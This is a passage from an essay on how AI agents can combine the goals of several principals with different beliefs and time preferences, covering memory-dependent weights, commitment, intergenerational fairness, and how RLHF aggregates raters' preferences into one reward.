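The proof uses an investment that costs each principal 1 now and pays each of them 1 at every later step. The discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4, so at the time of the decision the investment is worth about 0.17 to the more patient principal and −0.33 to the other. If the agent reaches the decision after two steps, these values, discounted to the start, add up to about −0.003, so it should refuse. If it arrives after three steps, they add up to about 0.006, so it should invest. A memoryless policy must make the same choice in both cases. When many such decisions are linked together, choosing the best compromise is as hard as finding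 values that make a complicated logical formula true.

With a step counter, the problem becomes much easier. The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues has three steps.

1. Find the best actions for the most patient principal alone. Where several are equally good, use the next most patient principal's preferences to break the tie, and so on.
2. Calculate what each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from those actions. The less patient principals' gains shrink faster than the most patient principal's losses, so after some step no departure is worthwhile.
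3. Work backwards from that step, choosing the best action for each state at each earlier step.

The time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the discount factors are not too close together. If they are, the agent may have to plan very far ahead. In one of the paper's examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it has to plan 762 steps ahead. With factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, that rises to about 120,000 steps.

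Bahmani and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random problems with up to 100,000 states, and it remained practical. On problems with 30 states and two principals, the running time fell from about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other to about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. The algorithm received the transition probabilities as input in all these tests, so the results don't show how well an agent would do if it had to learn them.

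### Earlier work on several discount factors

The form of the best policy was already known. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz studied the same kind of objective in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). They showed that even a randomized memoryless policy can fall short of the best total by a fixed amount in problems with finitely many states and actions. They also proved that such problems always have an optimal policy that uses only the state and the date, doesn't randomize, and ignores the date from some point on, and they gave an algorithm for finding it. Bahmani and colleagues, who do not cite this work, add the hardness proof, the condition for fast computation and the tests.

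Researchers in this older field mostly had in mind one decision maker with several kinds of cost. *Mixed Criteria*, a survey chapter by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives the example of a manufacturer whose production costs fall at one rate as its methods improve, while the value of money falls at another. It traces such combined criteria back to 1982, and one of the first two papers was about maintaining a state's road surfaces.

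The proof adds the date to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student report at the Technion in Israel, writes out the reward. The agent uses the largest discount factor, β₁, and its reward at step n is

Σₖ (βₖ/β₁)ⁿ rₖ

where rₖ is principal k's reward and βₖ their discount factor. For the procrastinating agent, this is 0.3 for work on any day and 0.5 × (5/9)ⁿ for play on day n. Pitis's weights give the same reward if the agent discounts as Alice does.

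The agent can eventually ignore the date because one principal is more patient than all the others. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends the result to certain infinite lists of discount factors that start with the largest. The extension doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting. As an earlier section showed, a group discounts hyperbolically when its members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such a group has no most patient member, so its agent may have to keep track of the date indefinitely.

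A designer might want to guarantee Bob a minimum, since his weight shrinks so quickly. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers constraints of this kind. If some policy can meet them, an optimal policy exists that again ignores the date from some step on. Before then it may have to randomize, but one guarantee adds at most one extra action. If the guarantee applies to Bob's discounted total from the first evening, it doesn't protect him for long, because the robot can meet it by serving him early.

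Some evidence suggests that the date also matters for agents that learn. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues approximated hyperbolic discounting by combining value estimates with different discount factors, but their agent's policy didn't depend on time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, made the policy depend on time and reported notably better performance on Atari video games. Each of their agents had a single objective, so the experiment tests only the need for a time-dependent policy.

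### What remains of the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Pitis attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can describe any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Whether several principals' goals fit this description depends on what counts as the state.

Abel and colleagues had already shown that some goals, such as having the blinds open in exactly one of two rooms, have no Markov reward even with one principal. That goal makes the right action in one room depend on what the robot does in the other. In Pitis's theorem, each principal's goal has a Markov reward, and the agent needs memory only when the designer combines the goals.

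A Markov reward on the enlarged state can combine the goals without overriding a shared indifference or ignoring anyone, but no Markov reward on the original state can. We can check this with Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, which says that a shared first step may only multiply the gap between two futures by a non-negative factor that depends on that step. The procrastination example violates the axiom on the original state, because adding a day of play at the start of both "play once, then work" and "always work" changes the gap between them from 0.20 to −0.02.

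If the state includes the date, these are no longer the same two futures. The plan with a day of play is worth 0.278 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.978 from day 1, using Alice's discount factor and that day's weights, and the plan without one is worth 3. The gap is already −0.022, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives −0.02, as the axiom requires.

By itself, this gives the reward hypothesis little support, because any history-dependent reward becomes Markov if the state contains the entire history. The more useful finding is that the agent only has to remember one number per principal, or just the date if their discount factors are constant. The result still assumes that the aggregate maximizes expected utility, so it doesn't answer Diamond's objection about the coin toss.

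*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general way to find the smallest memory that a set of preferences requires, for one decision maker and a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same state, each plan is as good after one as after the other, and both conditions still hold whatever happens next.

By this standard, the hotel's agent has to keep counting the years, because the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's doubles every year, which changes how the agent would rank some possible plans. To follow the best policy, it only has to count to two, and that is enough if the designer has listed every option in advance. But if the owners might later receive an offer for the hotel, the agent needs to know the current weights to judge it.

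## Who stays bound by the first plan

An agent that tracks weights can carry out a plan its principals made at the start. Pitis's agent tracks them using discount factors, and Critch and Russell's uses predictions. Both agents keep to the plan even if a principal later wants something else.

Suppose the first cake is red and, as everybody expected, every later cake is white. The weights stay at 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake every evening from then on. Bob accepted this policy because he was 90% sure that he would benefit. Alice was in the same position on the frozen lake, where one slip reduced her weight to zero.

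The impatient principal has a better complaint, because he made no mistake. In the procrastination example, the agent plays for Bob, the impatient one, on day 0 and works for Alice from day 1. On day 20, Bob cares about playing that day as much as he cared on day 0 about playing on day 0, but Alice's weight is now more than 100,000 times his. He knew this would happen and accepted it because on day 0 he hardly cared about day 20.

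### Commit, re-plan or plan ahead

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described how a single person can respond when today's plan conflicts with tomorrow's wishes:

- **Commit.** Choose the best plan now and make sure that nobody can change it.
- **Re-plan naively.** Choose the best plan at every step, expect to keep to it, and drop it as soon as another looks better.
- **Plan with foresight.** Choose the best option now, given what one will actually choose later.

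A robot can serve Alice and Bob one treat. Before discounting, each of them values it at 36 tonight, 50 tomorrow or 70 the evening after. Alice's daily discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and the robot averages their discounted values. Tonight it scores the three options at 36, 35 and 37.1, so it plans to wait for the third evening. If it uses equal weights again tomorrow, it will score serving the treat then at 50 and waiting at 49, so it will abandon its plan and serve the treat.

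| Response | What the robot does | Alice's value tonight | Bob's value tonight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Waits for the 70 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Re-plan naively | Plans to wait, then takes the 50 | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Plan with foresight | Takes the 36 tonight | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The naive robot ends up with the option it ranked last. The robot with foresight predicts that it would take the 50 tomorrow, so its real choice tonight is between 36 and 35. Commitment has the highest average, but it also gives Alice her favourite outcome, while foresight gives Bob his. So a designer who picks one of these responses also sides with one of the owners.

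Foresight does not always help, as the procrastinating agent showed.

It is also harder to compute. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, credit Strotz with treating today's self and all later selves as players in a game. The solution is a policy that no self wants to depart from if later selves follow it. Their algorithm improves the policy while holding its predictions of the future fixed, then corrects the predictions, and repeats. On two investment problems, it learned policies close to the known solutions. But the learned policy varied notably more between runs with non-exponential discounting than with exponential discounting.

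The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several ways to commit to a plan. One is to arrange a penalty, as a retirement scheme does by charging for early withdrawals. Here, a penalty of 2 for serving the treat tomorrow would be enough, because it would lower the 50 to 48, below the 49, and the robot would never incur the penalty. Another is force, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that a rational agent often needs neither, because it can be resolute and keep to its plan.

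Pitis's agent stays bound by its first plan because its weights change over time. Tomorrow they will be 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, so taking the 50 will score 70, waiting for the 70 will score 74.2, and the agent will wait.

Bratman defends resoluteness partly by asking how a planner will feel when the plan ends. Someone who saved for retirement will be glad they did, and someone who kept putting it off will regret it. This argument works well for one person. But after twenty days of work, Alice is glad the agent kept to the plan and Bob isn't, so the argument gives Bob no reason to accept the plan.

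### The first period as dictator

We can treat the household on each evening as a separate decision maker, or "generation". Commitment then gives the first generation control over all the others. Ferejohn and Page argued in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice* (1978) that for this kind of reason the usual rule of discounting the future "fails a test of fairness".

*Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2010) presents a theorem by Ferejohn and Page about an endless series of generations, each with its own ranking of whole futures. The theorem concerns rules that combine these into a social ranking and satisfy the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem other than non-dictatorship. The social ranking must also be stationary, meaning that if two futures begin with the same period, removing that period doesn't change how they compare. Ferejohn and Page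 proved that if any such rule exists, the first generation is a dictator, so society always follows the first generation's strict preferences.

No later generation can be the dictator. Suppose the second generation were, and that it cared only about the second dinner and preferred curry to stew. Society would then have to rank "soup, curry, stew" above "soup, stew, curry". Removing the soup leaves "curry, stew" and "stew, curry". The second dinner is now stew in the first sequence and curry in the other, so society would have to reverse its ranking, which violates stationarity. A first generation that cares only about the first dinner doesn't cause this problem, because it has no preference between two futures that begin with the same dinner.

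The first generation may have more complicated tastes, though. If it cares about the first dinner and then, in a tie, about the third, removing the soup again changes which dinners it compares. A 1980 proof showed that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible set of preferences, and Bossert and Suzumura showed that this is true even with fewer conditions.

They blame the stationarity axiom, because under it society still consults the first generation after that generation's period has passed. In their version, a generation's preferences disappear along with its period. If the axioms also restrict what the generations can care about, only one rule satisfies them, in which the first generation decides, the second decides whatever the first is indifferent about, and so on.

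Ferejohn and Page's theorem does not strictly cover a robot whose weights change, because the robot's ranking isn't stationary. But Pitis points out that first-period dictatorship is almost what time consistency means. If each day's ranking of plans must match the previous day's ranking of the same plans, the first day's preferences determine every later ranking. He objects that people's preferences change and that the living should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

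### Giving every generation a weight

An impartial planner could instead add up the preferences of all the generations, with a positive weight on each. This is time-consistent, because the planner uses the same sum throughout. But with infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink for their total to be finite.

Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and each generation's utility lies between 0 and 1. All the generations after the tenth then have a combined weight of 1/1024. If the weighted utilities of the first ten favour an option by more than that, later generations can't change the result. If the weights shrink more slowly, more generations have a say, but the early ones still decide. With weights that fall by 1% per generation, for example, the first 460 generations hold 99% of the total. Whenever the planner prefers one option to another, some finite group of early generations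 decides the choice, although a closer choice may need a larger group. Pitis calls this a "finite prefix dictatorship" and considers it little better than rule by the first generation.

The planner could treat all generations equally by maximizing the long-run average. In the procrastination example, always working is worth 3.00 every day, while playing once and then working is worth 3.20 on the first day and 3.00 on every later one. Playing once is better for the first day's decision maker and no worse for the others, but both plans have the same long-run average, so the planner has no reason to prefer it. Pitis concludes that this kind of equal treatment conflicts with the Pareto principle.

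The Pareto principle here applies to days, not to Alice and Bob. The first day's decision maker gains, but Alice's total falls from 3.00 to 2.70.

### Committing for a while

Because of discounting, the first decision maker hardly cares what happens far in the future, which allows a compromise. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the value from the first day's standpoint is already about 3.09, more than always working would give, whatever happens afterwards. Pitis's *N-step commitment* therefore lets the agent keep to its plan for N steps and then resets the weights to their starting values.

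In the procrastination example, this agent plays once every N days. If N is 7, the value on the first day is 2.93, which is worse than always working. If N is 30, the value rises to 3.19, compared with 3.20 under full commitment, and Bob gets a day of play every 30 days instead of one day ever.

The agent is time-inconsistent only at the resets, but there it abandons the plan completely. Alice's weight is far higher than Bob's the day before a reset and equal to it the next morning. The only justification for the reset date is when the household bought the robot.

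Pitis prefers *historical discounting*, which spreads the change over time. After every step, the agent updates each principal's number yᵢ as follows:

new yᵢ = η × (yᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × wᵢ

The term in brackets is the update from the previous section. The last term, wᵢ, is the weight the current generation would give the principal if it started afresh. The number η, between 0 and 1, determines how much the past counts. The agent is fully committed when η is 1 and starts again at every step when η is 0.

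Suppose η is 0.95, γ is 1 and both weights start at 1. Bob's share of the total weight falls from 50% to about 15% within a week, then climbs back to about 22% and stays there. Under full commitment, his share is below 2% after a week and keeps falling. In both cases the agent plays once and then works, but if η is 0.95, an unusually good festival can still lead it to play years later.

How good the festival must be for the agent to play depends on γ. If γ is 0.9, Bob's long-run share is only about 10%, so the agent would keep working even if the festival made play worth 2. With γ at 1, the agent would play for the same festival. Under full commitment, γ made no difference to what the agent did, but under historical discounting the designer has to justify the choice of γ.

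Pitis also tested the rule on preferences that change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops caring about play as such and starts to value an occasional day off. It gets a reward of 0.5 for a day of play if it has not played in the last nine steps, and it discounts these rewards by 0.9. The table gives the best plan for several values of η and its value to the first day's decision maker.

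| η | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

Moving from 1 to 0.98 lowers the first decision maker's value by 0.002, while later ones gain far more. On a day when play is due, they value playing every tenth step at about 3.31 and working forever at 3.00. I think this is a strong case against full commitment when tastes change. The case is weaker when tastes don't change, because departing from the plan then only gives Bob back influence he had traded away.

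A designer could soften lost bets in the same way, although Pitis doesn't discuss this. Suppose Alice's weight rises to 0.9 after the red cake, and after every evening the robot moves both weights a tenth of the way back towards 0.5. Alice gets the first nine cakes, and the robot splits them from the tenth evening on. Before the first cake, each owner expects 27 an evening from the permanent bet, but with this change each expects only 20 from the tenth evening on, so both would vote against it at the start.

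### Owners who can leave or renegotiate

Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which openly settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are over. Bob may not be willing. Suppose either owner can leave from the second evening on, and each would then get 10 an evening. After a red cake, Bob expects nothing from the robot, so he leaves, and Alice's winnings fall from 30 to 10.

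A robot that anticipates this can offer Bob just enough to stay. After the first evening, it tosses a fair coin to decide between giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it, so Bob gets 10 on average and Alice gets 25. This amounts to raising Bob's weight from 0.1 to ⅓, where the robot is indifferent between the two divisions. Before the first cake, each owner expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 from each of these later evenings, which is less than the 27 from a binding bet but more than the 20 from always splitting. If each owner could get 20 alone, the loser of any bet over these evenings would leave.

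Renegotiation by mutual consent would not help Bob. As long as both owners have a positive weight, the robot's policy after any history is Pareto-optimal for their current expectations, so any change Bob would welcome makes Alice worse off. He needs leverage, such as the ability to leave. A robot that returns to equal weights every evening in effect gives him that leverage, whatever he agreed to earlier.

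Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent. They also recommend bargaining models in which principals can partly detect each other's intentions.

Priority can also shift towards one person when members hide what they want. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that must repeatedly choose one joint action. Each period, members privately learn which action they would like best, and they can't pay one another. In the long run, the best scheme always adopts the same member's favourite action.

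### Owners who arrive later

Carol moved in on day 10 and had no part in the original plan. Her share of the weight depended on an arbitrary choice of γ.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, count later people's preferences from the start. In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about that period and later ones but not earlier ones, and has a child with the same tastes and way of discounting. The usual Pareto condition requires the planner to agree whenever everyone now alive agrees. Feng and Ke's *intergenerational Pareto* is weaker and leaves the planner more freedom, because it requires this only when everyone in the current generation and every later one agrees.

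They prove that the planner can then use one constant discount factor and still give everyone in every generation a positive weight. If people discount exponentially and have the same tastes, the planner's factor must be higher than the least patient person's. If their tastes differ enough and the time horizon is long enough, it must be higher than the most patient person's.

We can see how this works in the household by treating tomorrow's Alice as a new person, as Feng and Ke also do in a supplement. Suppose the robot discounts by 0.95. Tonight's Alice counts tomorrow at 0.9, so the robot makes up the difference by adding a weight of 0.05 on tomorrow's Alice. For Bob it adds 0.45. It repeats this for every later evening, and all the weights are positive. The robot then maximizes an ordinary fixed-weight sum with a single discount factor, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

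If the robot used a factor of 0.7, it would have to give tomorrow's Alice a weight of −0.2 and act against her wishes. The threshold is lower when Alice and Bob have the same tastes, because extra weight on the later Bobs can compensate.

The drawback is that the robot may overrule everyone present. Suppose a treat is worth 10 tonight or 10.8 tomorrow. Alice values the later treat at 9.72 and Bob values it at 5.4, so both want the treat tonight. The robot values the later treat at 10.26 and makes them wait, because tomorrow's Alice and Bob would rather have it then.

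Feng and Ke defend such decisions with the example of a selfish generation that would ruin the environment for its own consumption. Its members may all agree, but the people who would suffer have no say. The defence also works for Carol, if the designer expects someone like her to move in. It is less convincing when the only future people are the same Alice and Bob one day older, who could have decided for themselves to wait.

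## What the results imply for AI systems that serve many people

The household robot's designer can ask Alice, Bob and Carol what they want and then choose their weights. A company that trains a language model for millions of people asks only a small sample of them, and often nobody chooses weights. The training method still combines the sample's preferences, and the theorems help explain the consequences of how it does so.

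### How training from human feedback adds people up

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer pools all the choices and fits a reward model that scores any answer, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual reward model predicts that a rater will choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for A gives 73%. The model treats raters as imperfect observers of a single correct ranking. If they disagree about what is good, fitting the scores combines their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how it does so.

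Suppose someone asks the model whether to tell a friend that his novel is dull. The candidate answers are a blunt one, a tactful one and a long-winded version of the tactful one. 60% of raters rank them blunt, tactful, long-winded, and the other 40% rank them tactful, long-winded, blunt.

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to tactful | Preferred to long-winded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
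| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Long-winded | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The last column gives each answer's Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers that answer to a random alternative. With unlimited comparisons, a fitted reward model that can give each answer any score ranks the answers exactly by their Borda scores.

The proof has two steps. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for an answer equals the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so answers with higher win rates get higher scores. Ernst Zermelo published the first step in a 1929 paper on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to language models in 2023.

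In the example, the tactful answer therefore gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer it to the blunt answer, although only 40% do.

We can read a Borda score as a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. Each rater's utility for an answer is the share of the alternatives that they rank below it, and every rater has the same weight. But these utilities don't measure how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, and they depend on which alternatives are on the list, as Alice's did when the robot could also practise the drums at midnight.

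Without the long-winded answer, for instance, the blunt answer wins by 60% to 40%. Adding the long-winded answer, which is a worse version of the tactful one, makes the tactful answer win. This matters for language models because the candidates usually come from a model that may phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

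The last training step can magnify these effects. In the simplest analysis, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises the model for high scores. Suppose β is 10 and the model is equally likely to give the blunt and the tactful answer before this step. Afterwards, the blunt answer is 58 times as likely as the tactful one if those are the only candidates, but the tactful answer is 21 times as likely as the blunt one if the long-winded answer is added.

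Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to a majority vote. Fitting the scores then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The blunt answer wins two comparisons, the tactful one wins one and the long-winded one wins none, so reducing the ratings to majority votes reverses the result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make such choices very differently and that technical reports often give only some of the reasons or none.

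A reward model can even rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. It has to score answers that nobody has rated, so in practice it relies on features that answers share and can't give each answer its own score. Suppose, as a toy case, that the score has to be a fixed number times the answer's length. All the raters prefer 100 words to 200, but they prefer 1,000 words to either. The two comparisons with the longest answer outweigh the third in the fit, so the fixed number is positive and the 200-word answer scores higher than the 100-word one, which violates weak Pareto. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur with a broad family of fitting methods and with richer reward models.

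Comparisons also can't show which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose 60% of raters value the blunt answer at 10 and the tactful one at 9, while the other 40% value the tactful one at 10 and the blunt one at 0. The tactful answer then averages 9.4 and the blunt one 6. If the majority instead value the tactful answer at 0, and the minority value the blunt one at 9, the blunt answer averages 9.6 and the tactful one 4. The raters make the same choices in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can supply the missing information under mild conditions.

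All of this assumes that raters have settled preferences, as Harsanyi's theorem does for principals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some none. If so, a developer can't tell from the choices alone how much of the raters' disagreement is about values.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

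One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the win rates directly instead of turning them into scores. It finds a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In the example, the method always gives the blunt answer, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. If majority preferences form a cycle, as they did when three voters chose between streams of consumption, the method randomizes among the answers in the cycle. No single reward can represent such a cycle, because a reward always ranks policies transitively.

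*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but starts from each person's own preferences instead of pooled ratings. It assumes that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. A model's *impact* is a list of how much more of each feature the model delivers than one that chooses answers at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

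For example, suppose half of all requests involve a choice between a shorter and a longer answer, and the other half a choice between a warmer and a cooler one. A unit of brevity is worth 3 to Alice and −2 to Bob, and a unit of warmth is worth 1 to each. The table compares three of the rule types that Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss.

| Rule | What the model chooses | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
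| Maximize the sum | Always shorter, always warmer | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Maximize the sum, with nobody below 0 | Shorter 75% of the time, always warmer | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Follow one person drawn at random | Shorter half the time, always warmer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the first rule, Bob can gain by exaggerating. If he claims that brevity is worth −4 to him, the combined weight on brevity becomes −1, so the model always chooses the longer answer and his real welfare rises to 0.75. Under the third rule, nobody gains by lying, but the total is lower. The second rule is a constrained objective, like the earlier one that kept Bob's utility above zero, so it violates the independence axiom.

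Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using only weighted sums. The theorem supports them only if everyone uses the same probabilities.

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) assume that each stakeholder has a minimum standard. The designer looks for a lottery over the available systems that meets every standard on average, rather than adding utilities. In their example, no single system is acceptable to everyone.

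| Stakeholder | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Minimum | Lottery (25%, 60%, 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

A company could implement such a lottery by sending 25% of requests to the first system, 60% to the second and 15% to the third. The algorithm proposes lotteries, and stakeholders say only whether they accept each one. The algorithm either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists, in which case the designer needs better options. It never compares one stakeholder's utility with another's.

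But when several lotteries are acceptable, the method doesn't choose among them, so the problem of choosing weights returns. A stakeholder may also get a better deal by overstating their minimum. And because stakeholders judge the options by their own beliefs, they may all accept the same lottery for incompatible reasons.

### Where the theorems' premises hold

Whether the impossibility results matter for a system depends on who its principals are and how it runs. The table shows the typical situation in three cases.

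| | Assistant used by one person at a time | Agent shared by a household or office | System owned jointly by firms or states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do beliefs differ? | Among raters, yes | Yes | Yes, and owners may conceal them |
| Do time preferences differ? | Probably, but ratings hardly show it | Yes | Probably |
| Is the policy fixed in advance? | By the developer, until the next model | Rarely, since someone can change the instructions | Only if a contract or treaty binds the owners |
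| Does the agent have long memory? | Perhaps, but separately for each user | It needs one | It could keep full records |

If an assistant can adapt to each user, most requests involve no trade-off between users. Giving Alice short answers doesn't prevent it from giving Bob long ones, so the same policy maximizes the weighted sum of their objectives for any positive weights. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a separate reward for each group or adjust a shared one for each user. They also note the worry that personal assistants will reinforce what people already think. Trade-offs remain when one reward has to serve everyone or when an answer affects somebody other than the user.

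The pooled reward reflects raters' beliefs as well as their tastes. A rater who thinks a medicine is dangerous will reject an answer that recommends it, even if they want the same outcomes as the other raters. The reward model treats this disagreement as a difference in taste, and raters whose beliefs prove correct gain no extra weight later.

Time preferences matter less here, because a comparison between two finished answers shows little about how much someone values the future. They will matter more as assistants take on long tasks. Pitis extends his theorem to systems that choose at random, as language models do. If a model chooses A three times as often as B, Pitis treats the difference in utility as proportional to the logarithm of 3. Adding up such utilities leads to the same impossibility when time preferences differ. He says his reasons for inferring utilities from choice frequencies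 are practical, since there are simple counterexamples to the choice rule this relies on.

An AI system that serves a household or office fits the theorems best. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) explains that conflicts between users are difficult for methods built for one person to handle, partly because preferences are subjective and hard to quantify. In practice, designers often write a rule for resolving conflicts into the agent's instructions. In one test scenario in *MAP* (2025), a care robot serves residents in alphabetical order when their preferences and schedules conflict, so Alice would always come before Bob.

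Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks with several simulated users. They describe the agent's problem as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. The agent doesn't choose the weights or rules, so the tests measure whether a model can follow a given policy, not whether it can find a fair one.

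In the first task, users give instructions that may conflict, and instructions from users with more authority take precedence. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. This rule isn't a weighted sum, because the executive's weakest preference overrides the engineer's strongest. Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate at following the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94% to 87%, and GLM-5.3's from 94% to 91%.

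In the second task, the agent guards confidential information. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to the information. In the third task, the agent arranges a meeting while users gradually reveal their availability. The best model succeeded 80% of the time.

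These results come from invented scenarios, and Yang and colleagues had to put all the users' messages into a single user's turn because the interfaces had no separate roles for different people. Even so, the tests show a problem that the theorems assume doesn't exist. An agent that sometimes loses track of who asked for what can't reliably keep a separate weight for each person.

Users also keep information from one another, whereas Critch and Russell's theorem assumes they know each other's beliefs. Whoever writes the agent's instructions can usually change them, so nobody can count on the agent to settle a bet later.

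An agent may deal with people who are not its principals. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that act for one person while talking to a counterparty, such as a vendor, whose interests may conflict with that person's. Alice and Bob could each have such an agent and let the two negotiate. Neither agent would need a combined reward, but the household would lose the advantages of a shared plan unless the agents could commit their owners to an agreement.

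Critch and Russell give the example of a web-based security system shared by several companies or nations. Such owners have conflicting beliefs and may differ in patience, so the theorems would apply if they could commit to a policy. But rivals have reasons to hide their forecasts, and each can try to regain control after an unfavourable result.

### Sharing instead of racing

Critch wrote the paper with Russell mainly to start a research programme that would help avert an arms race. They imagine two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful autonomous system together. If the nations can't agree on its policy, each may prefer to build its own, and the competition would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A shared system that respects both nations' beliefs is more attractive to each than one that ignores them, so it could make cooperation more likely.

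In the cake example, splitting the cake is worth 20 to each side and the bet is worth 27, so settling bets changes the decision only if each side values a race at between 20 and 27.

| Each nation's view of the race for a prize worth 30 | Value of racing | What would persuade it to share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sure to win, 25% chance of a disaster worth 0 | 18 | An equal split |
| 80% sure to win, no chance of disaster | 24 | Only a system that settles bets |
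| 95% sure to win, no chance of disaster | 28.5 | Neither |

The theorem helps in the cases between the first and last rows. A simpler agreement would be enough in the first row, and in the last row the nations are too confident for any version of the agreement to work.

Even there, a shared system can't settle every disagreement. The nations disagree about who would win the race, but if they share a system, the race never happens and the system never observes the answer. They would have to disagree about something the system can observe, such as the colour of the cake, and be willing to stake their influence on it.

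Critch and Russell's claim about better contracts also depends on the losing side accepting the result. A family may lose some cake on a bet, but a state could lose its say over a system that affects its security. The state would probably demand a guaranteed minimum, which would reduce what both sides expect to gain from the bet.

Finally, a lack of good sharing rules may not be the main reason nations race. They may also doubt that a shared system would follow the agreed policy, or that the rival has stopped building its own. The theorem's assumptions exclude these doubts. Critch and Russell proved that a policy with fixed weights can be worse for both sides, by their own beliefs, than one whose weights change. The proof does not show that a better policy would lead nations to share, though that is the hope.

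### Agents that serve successive generations

Pitis considers his theorem relevant to AI systems that serve generations with different time preferences. He concludes that history-dependent rewards, or an equivalent addition to the state, are "likely necessary" for agents with several objectives or principals, and possibly for any advanced agent that affects many people.

Many current systems can easily meet this requirement. A reward model for a language model usually scores an answer together with the conversation so far, so its reward can already depend on that history. An agent with a clock can compute the weights whenever the discount factors are constant. Keeping a record across conversations and years is harder, as is knowing each principal's discount factor, which can't be inferred from the usual comparisons.

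He also simplifies the generations by treating each as a decision maker at one time step, whose preferences the designer already knows, and by assuming that their utilities are comparable. The designer of a system that will run for fifty years can't ask people who are not yet born how patient they are. Feng and Ke's planner, who gives later people a weight from the start, would also have to guess how patient they will be.

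Developers may also replace the agent long before its weights on the principals' objectives have shifted much. A company that trains a new model on new ratings every year in effect sets new weights each time, regardless of what the old model had stored. Pitis's historical discounting would make that change gradual only if the company passed the old weights on to the new model.

### Four ways to build a shared agent

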